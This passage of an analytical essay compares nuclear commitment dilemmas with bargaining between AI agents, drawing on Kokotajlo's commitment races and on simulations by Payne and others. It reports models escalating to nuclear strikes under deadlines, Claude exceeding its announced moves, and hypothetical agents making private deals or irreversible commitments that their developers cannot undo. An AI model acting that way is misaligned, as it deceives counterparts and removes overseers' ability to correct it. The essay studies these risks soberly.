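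| Little change in Taiwanese support for independence after a firm pledge | Taiwanese parties winning elections on a promise of independence after a firm pledge |
| More Chinese military pressure after American statements become weaker | More Chinese military pressure after American statements become firmer |

Chinese records will probably stay closed for decades, as the Soviet ones on Berlin and Cuba did. Trump's decision on the $14 billion package may offer a partial test much sooner. If he drops it and Chinese forces then operate less around Taiwan, that would support the view that Beijing responds to reassurance, whereas if the pressure grows, Sacks's reading of Xi is more likely to be right. Either result would be hard to interpret if Washington and Beijing changed their trade or technology policies at the same time.

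## Which lessons carry over to AI agents and which do not

Governments struggle to bind themselves, as decades of argument over Taiwan show. Binding an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by taking actions with little supervision, might be much easier, because its developer or the agent itself could write a commitment into its code. If such agents come to bargain with one another, for their owners or for goals of their own, they may face the problems that nuclear strategists have studied since the 1950s.

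### Racing to commit

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, the AI researcher Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent threatens anyone who seems likely to give in, and it gives in to credible threats, however unfair, unless it expects that to invite more threats. When two such agents play Chicken, the first to throw out its steering wheel wins, so both want to commit as soon as possible.

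Committing "first" here means committing before learning what the other agent has committed to, whatever the order in time. Once an agent discovers that its rival will never yield, its best option is to yield, so it does better to bind itself before finding out. Thinking longer would lead to wiser commitments, but it might also reveal that the rival has already committed to never yielding.

Commitments can clash when agents make them without knowing about each other. Suppose agents A and B must divide 100 units of computing time, of which A can use at most 50. Before they meet, each resolves to punish any rival that demands more than a fair share.

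- A defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division with the largest product of the two gains. It gives each agent 50.
- B uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. It gives A 33 and B 67, two thirds of the maximum in each case.

The claims add up to 117. Neither agent set out to bully the other, but each has committed to treating the other as a bully. These numbers are invented, but Kokotajlo uses the same two rules to show how two AIs could end up in all-out war years after committing to them.

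He expects AIs to be able to bind themselves more easily than people can. A person who swears lifelong revenge may cool down, while an AI could alter its own code to bind itself. When a friend of his was a toddler, she used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy. He asks readers to imagine how badly that would have gone if she had been able to commit to it.

### Reasons to doubt the comparison

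Kokotajlo holds these claims loosely and says he isn't certain the problem is big. He answers several objections. One is that clever agents would foresee the disaster and choose better commitments. He replies that they would be under pressure to commit before they had learned enough to do that. Another is that an agent foolish enough to rush into a commitment would fall for many other "act now" arguments and be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but doesn't count on it.

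He also accepts that reputation usually restrains threats when the stakes are low. Someone who gives a bully their lunch money can expect to lose it again the next day. Agents that deal with the same partners every day would have similar reasons to resist threats.

Most bargains between software agents would concern prices, deliveries or computing time. An agent that threatens to walk away from a sale can usually do so without serious harm to itself, unlike a government that threatens nuclear war. Schelling's house buyer is a closer model for such cases than the doomsday machine. The nuclear comparison becomes useful when a failed bargain would be disastrous for both sides.

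### Three models in a simulated crisis

Researchers have begun to study how language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, behave in simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

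Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose its actual move. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Occasionally an accident turned a nuclear move into a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident.

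Deadlines changed the results substantially. Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly showed restraint and lost all four of its games against other models. With one, it won six out of eight and used nuclear weapons every time. In one of these games, it was behind on the last of 15 turns and reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It launched a nuclear strike and won.

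Claude won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but only two of six when there was one. In one of the losses, Claude was close to victory on the eleventh of twelve turns and took GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

A deadline in compellence, such as Kennedy's to Khrushchev, presses the target to comply. Payne's deadlines instead pressed whichever side was losing to gamble, which is closer to Germany's fear in 1914 that waiting would make defeat certain. Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadlines cannot be fully separated from the stories that came with them. In one deadline scenario, each side was told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, that defeat would destroy the regime.

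Threats seldom made the other side back off. Payne counted 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), and the opponent lowered its level of force on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 per cent. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often models backed off without being threatened. GPT-5.2 also made 241 of the threats and often failed to act on them, so the result largely describes how models respond to an opponent known for bluffing.

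Payne also concludes, from the games in which a model played itself, that high credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict.

| Model playing itself | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear move, including threats | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

Two Claudes that believed each other's threats did escalate quickly. But two equally credible GPT-5.2s played all 40 turns and only hinted at nuclear use, and the Geminis, which had little credibility, made a nuclear move soonest. Each result comes from a single game, and Claude and GPT-5.2 played different scenarios. Credibility may speed up a conflict between players already inclined to escalate, but one game cannot establish that.

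No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne finds this somewhat alarming and suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than giving way. A simpler explanation is that territory decided the winner, so a model that conceded could only lose ground.

The game is also a poor test of commitment, because no player could bind itself to a move. A player that broke its word lost only reputation, and Claude took advantage of this. At low levels of force its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but at middle levels, where nuclear threats began, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time.

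### One model, three kinds of test

Two studies from August 2026 used simpler questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of a Washington research institute and Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts. Each model answered every version of every question five times. In the 76 scenarios about crises, the choices were no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Depending on the model, nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 per cent of the answers and nuclear use less than 2 per cent.

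Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models for the last move in a ten-round board game. Each model advised a country with nuclear weapons against one that had none. Launching guaranteed victory, but in one version the country was going to win anyway. In that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs when the prompt was in English, but never when it was in Japanese. Most of the other models launched nearly every time in any language. Because the opponent could not retaliate, the study tests a model's willingness to kill for a win and reveals little about threats between equals.

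All three studies included GPT-5.2.

| Study | Task | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with deadline | Lead a state for 12 to 20 turns | Every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Less than 2% of answers |
| Touchent, in English | Advise on the last move against a defenceless opponent | Every run |

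The percentages count different things, but the gap between them is too wide for that to be the only cause. How often the model uses nuclear weapons depends heavily on the task, and its answers can change even when the task stays the same. Across all eight models, Jensen and colleagues found that the five answers to a crisis question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

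### What a model playing a president can show

A model in these tests gets its goal from the prompt. Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as cunning, dramatic and unpredictable, so it isn't surprising that Gemini, playing that leader, called its unpredictability a tool. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its distinctive style. But Jensen and colleagues found that models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. An adviser should perhaps give different countries different advice, but the gap shows how much of the behaviour depends on the assigned role.

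An agent with goals of its own would care what happened after the game, and might hide its intentions or refuse to play. It would also have something to lose, whereas nothing the model wants, if it wants anything, depends on who controls the imaginary territory. The models have also learned from a large body of writing on Cold War strategy, so when they reason like Schelling, this may show only that they have absorbed his ideas.

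The studies are better evidence about models that people use as advisers or negotiators. A government would also give such a model a role, a goal and perhaps a deadline, and would want to know that rewording these could change its recommendation. Even then, the results apply to particular versions, and Payne expected newer models to replace the three he tested soon.

### Last-minute doubts, speed and fear

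The simulations provide little evidence about agents with their own goals, so the comparison with nuclear crises has to rest on how the two situations differ. Although the reassurance people take from Petrov's decision in 1983 carries over worst, July 1914 carries over best because the danger then came from plans governments had made before they knew what the dispute would be about.

Petrov could have second thoughts, as the Tsar did when he cancelled his first mobilisation order. Software that carries out a commitment will not reconsider unless someone has designed it to, which makes lock-in more likely. Using software may also remove the obstacle that Kavka saw to nuclear deterrence. He argued that a rational and good person could not form the intention to retaliate, but a developer might be able to train an agent to form it.

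The speed of AI agents makes lock-in less likely between the agents but more likely for the people supervising them. In 1914 Bethmann's demand that Austria negotiate went unanswered while the armies prepared, but two agents could exchange hundreds of proposals in the time it took to decode one telegram. They may therefore have committed themselves before anyone supervising them reads the first message. Schwartz and Horowitz note that some scholars have the same worry about autonomous weapons, which could escalate a fight before humans could step in.

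Fear made Kennedy and Khrushchev careful in 1962, and Payne suggests that models may treat nuclear war so coolly because they lack it. An agent with backup copies might not expect to die at all. In the critical-risk formula, cutting the loss in a disaster from 1,000 to 90 raises the highest risk of disaster a player will accept for a gain of 10 from about 1 per cent to 10 per cent. Two agents with so little to lose would stay in a dangerous contest much longer, and the contest would be more likely to end in disaster. But fear also makes governments hasty, as when they adopt launch on warning. An agent that its rival cannot destroy has less reason to act first, like a government whose submarines are safe from attack.

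### Inspectable code, copies and numbers

Agents that could read each other's code could prove more easily than the owner of a doomsday machine that a commitment existed and had no hidden off-switch. If they read the code before committing themselves, they could see a clash coming, which Russia could not do in 1914 because Germany had kept its plan to seize Liège secret. But a commitment that a rival can verify is also worth more, so agents that expect inspection have a stronger reason to race to commit first. Inspection therefore reduces lock-in only if it comes before the commitments. Even then it may help only a little, because people cannot yet reliably predict from a language model's weights how it will bargain. Agents would also need to be sure that the code they read was the code that was running.

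Copies of one agent might avoid a collision. In the game of Chicken, a copy that knows its rival will make the same choice compares only two outcomes, both holding back or both escalating, so it holds back. Today's models do not make the same choice reliably enough for this. Jensen and colleagues often got different answers from the same model, though shuffling the order of the options may have caused some of the disagreement.

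An AI agent supervised by a copy of itself is more prone to lock-in, because the copy is more likely than a different supervisor to repeat the agent's mistakes. Similarly, one faulty chip misled several command centres in 1980. On the submarine B-59 in 1962, by contrast, Arkhipov could calm his captain, according to one officer's account, because he read the American signals differently.

Incompatible commitments also become more likely as the number of parties grows. The Cuban crisis had two main players, while July 1914 had at least five great powers with commitments to one another. Two agents form one pair, but ten form 45. If each pair has a 1 per cent chance of holding incompatible commitments, and the chances are independent, the risk of at least one clash among ten agents is about 36 per cent. The number of distinct parties could stay small if many agents are copies of the same AI.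 In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies that each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, and said this would amount to "basically 10 minds".

### Side deals, conditions and developers

Kennedy could promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey because almost nobody would know about it. Agents whose messages and code are open to everyone could not make such a secret deal. That makes lock-in more likely for an agent whose bargaining position depends on never being seen to yield, though an agent without voters or allies may have less need to hide a concession. If agents can talk in private, they may also make deals that their developers don't know about, which would lower the risk of a clash between the agents but weaken people's control over both. None of the three studies allowed private bargains, so none could have produced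 a settlement like Kennedy and Khrushchev's.

Software may be better than governments at making conditional commitments. Washington has never found a precise way to make its help for Taiwan depend on who provokes a war. In 1914 neither Russia nor Germany wanted to be the first to stop mobilising. Two programs could each contain an instruction to stop at noon if the other contained the same instruction, which would make lock-in less likely with very little downside. AI models already seem inclined to attach conditions. When Jensen and colleagues added a "none of the above" option to some arms control questions, 14 of 24 answers used it, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation.

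Conditions that depend on fairness remain difficult, as agents A and B found when they divided their computing time. One possible remedy is to limit the damage when claims overlap. A and B's claims exceed the total by about 17 units. If each had agreed beforehand to give up slightly more than the overlap, say 20 units, A would end up with 30 and B with 47. They would avoid a war, and neither would have a reason to overclaim, because each would have done a little better by claiming less. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post, first claimed to solve commitment races fully. It now acknowledges a potentially fatal flaw and claims only that the method might keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

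Today's agents also have developers who can retrain them or shut them down. These developers resemble the third party who could cancel the house buyer's bet in Schelling's example. Their control makes lock-in less likely, but it also makes the agent's promises and threats less credible, as escape clauses do in alliance treaties. Touchent notes that providers can change a model without notice, so the next version may not keep a promise made by the current one.

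Developer intervention works as a safeguard only if the developer notices the problem in time and wants to act. When two rival companies' agents are in a dispute, each company can stop only its own agent, and may fear that doing so will let the other win. An agent that expected its developers to retrain it might also rush to make commitments that the developers could not undo, for example by giving someone else control of money.

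### A short record from a world that survived

The nuclear evidence is also weak. Only about 80 years have passed since the first nuclear weapons, and states have seldom backed a demand with a threat to use them. Payne adds that the record may suffer from survivorship bias, because we can study only crises that ended without nuclear use. The norm against using nuclear weapons may look strong because it has never been under enough pressure to break.

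If 1,000 worlds each had a 1 per cent yearly risk of a nuclear war that left nobody to write its history, about 448 would remain after 80 years. At a yearly risk of 5 per cent, only about 17 would remain. In both cases, the surviving historians would find no such war on record. Because of this bias, they could not tell the two risks apart by counting the wars in their own history.

A nuclear war would probably leave survivors and some records, so eight decades without one are informative. Near misses also provide evidence. But the sample includes no crises that ended in nuclear war, which would have taught the most. Kennedy's decision not to retaliate for the U-2 shootdown looks wise partly because nothing worse followed. Historians cannot compare it with crises in which a leader showed the same restraint and nuclear war still broke out.

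Researchers can study AI agents without waiting for real crises. Payne argues that models can play thousands of games, which would show how often commitments clash and what happens when they do. But failures in those games would have little consequence, and an agent that behaves well when little is at stake may not do so when it is about to lose something important. GPT-5.2 seemed safely restrained in Payne's simulation until it had a deadline.
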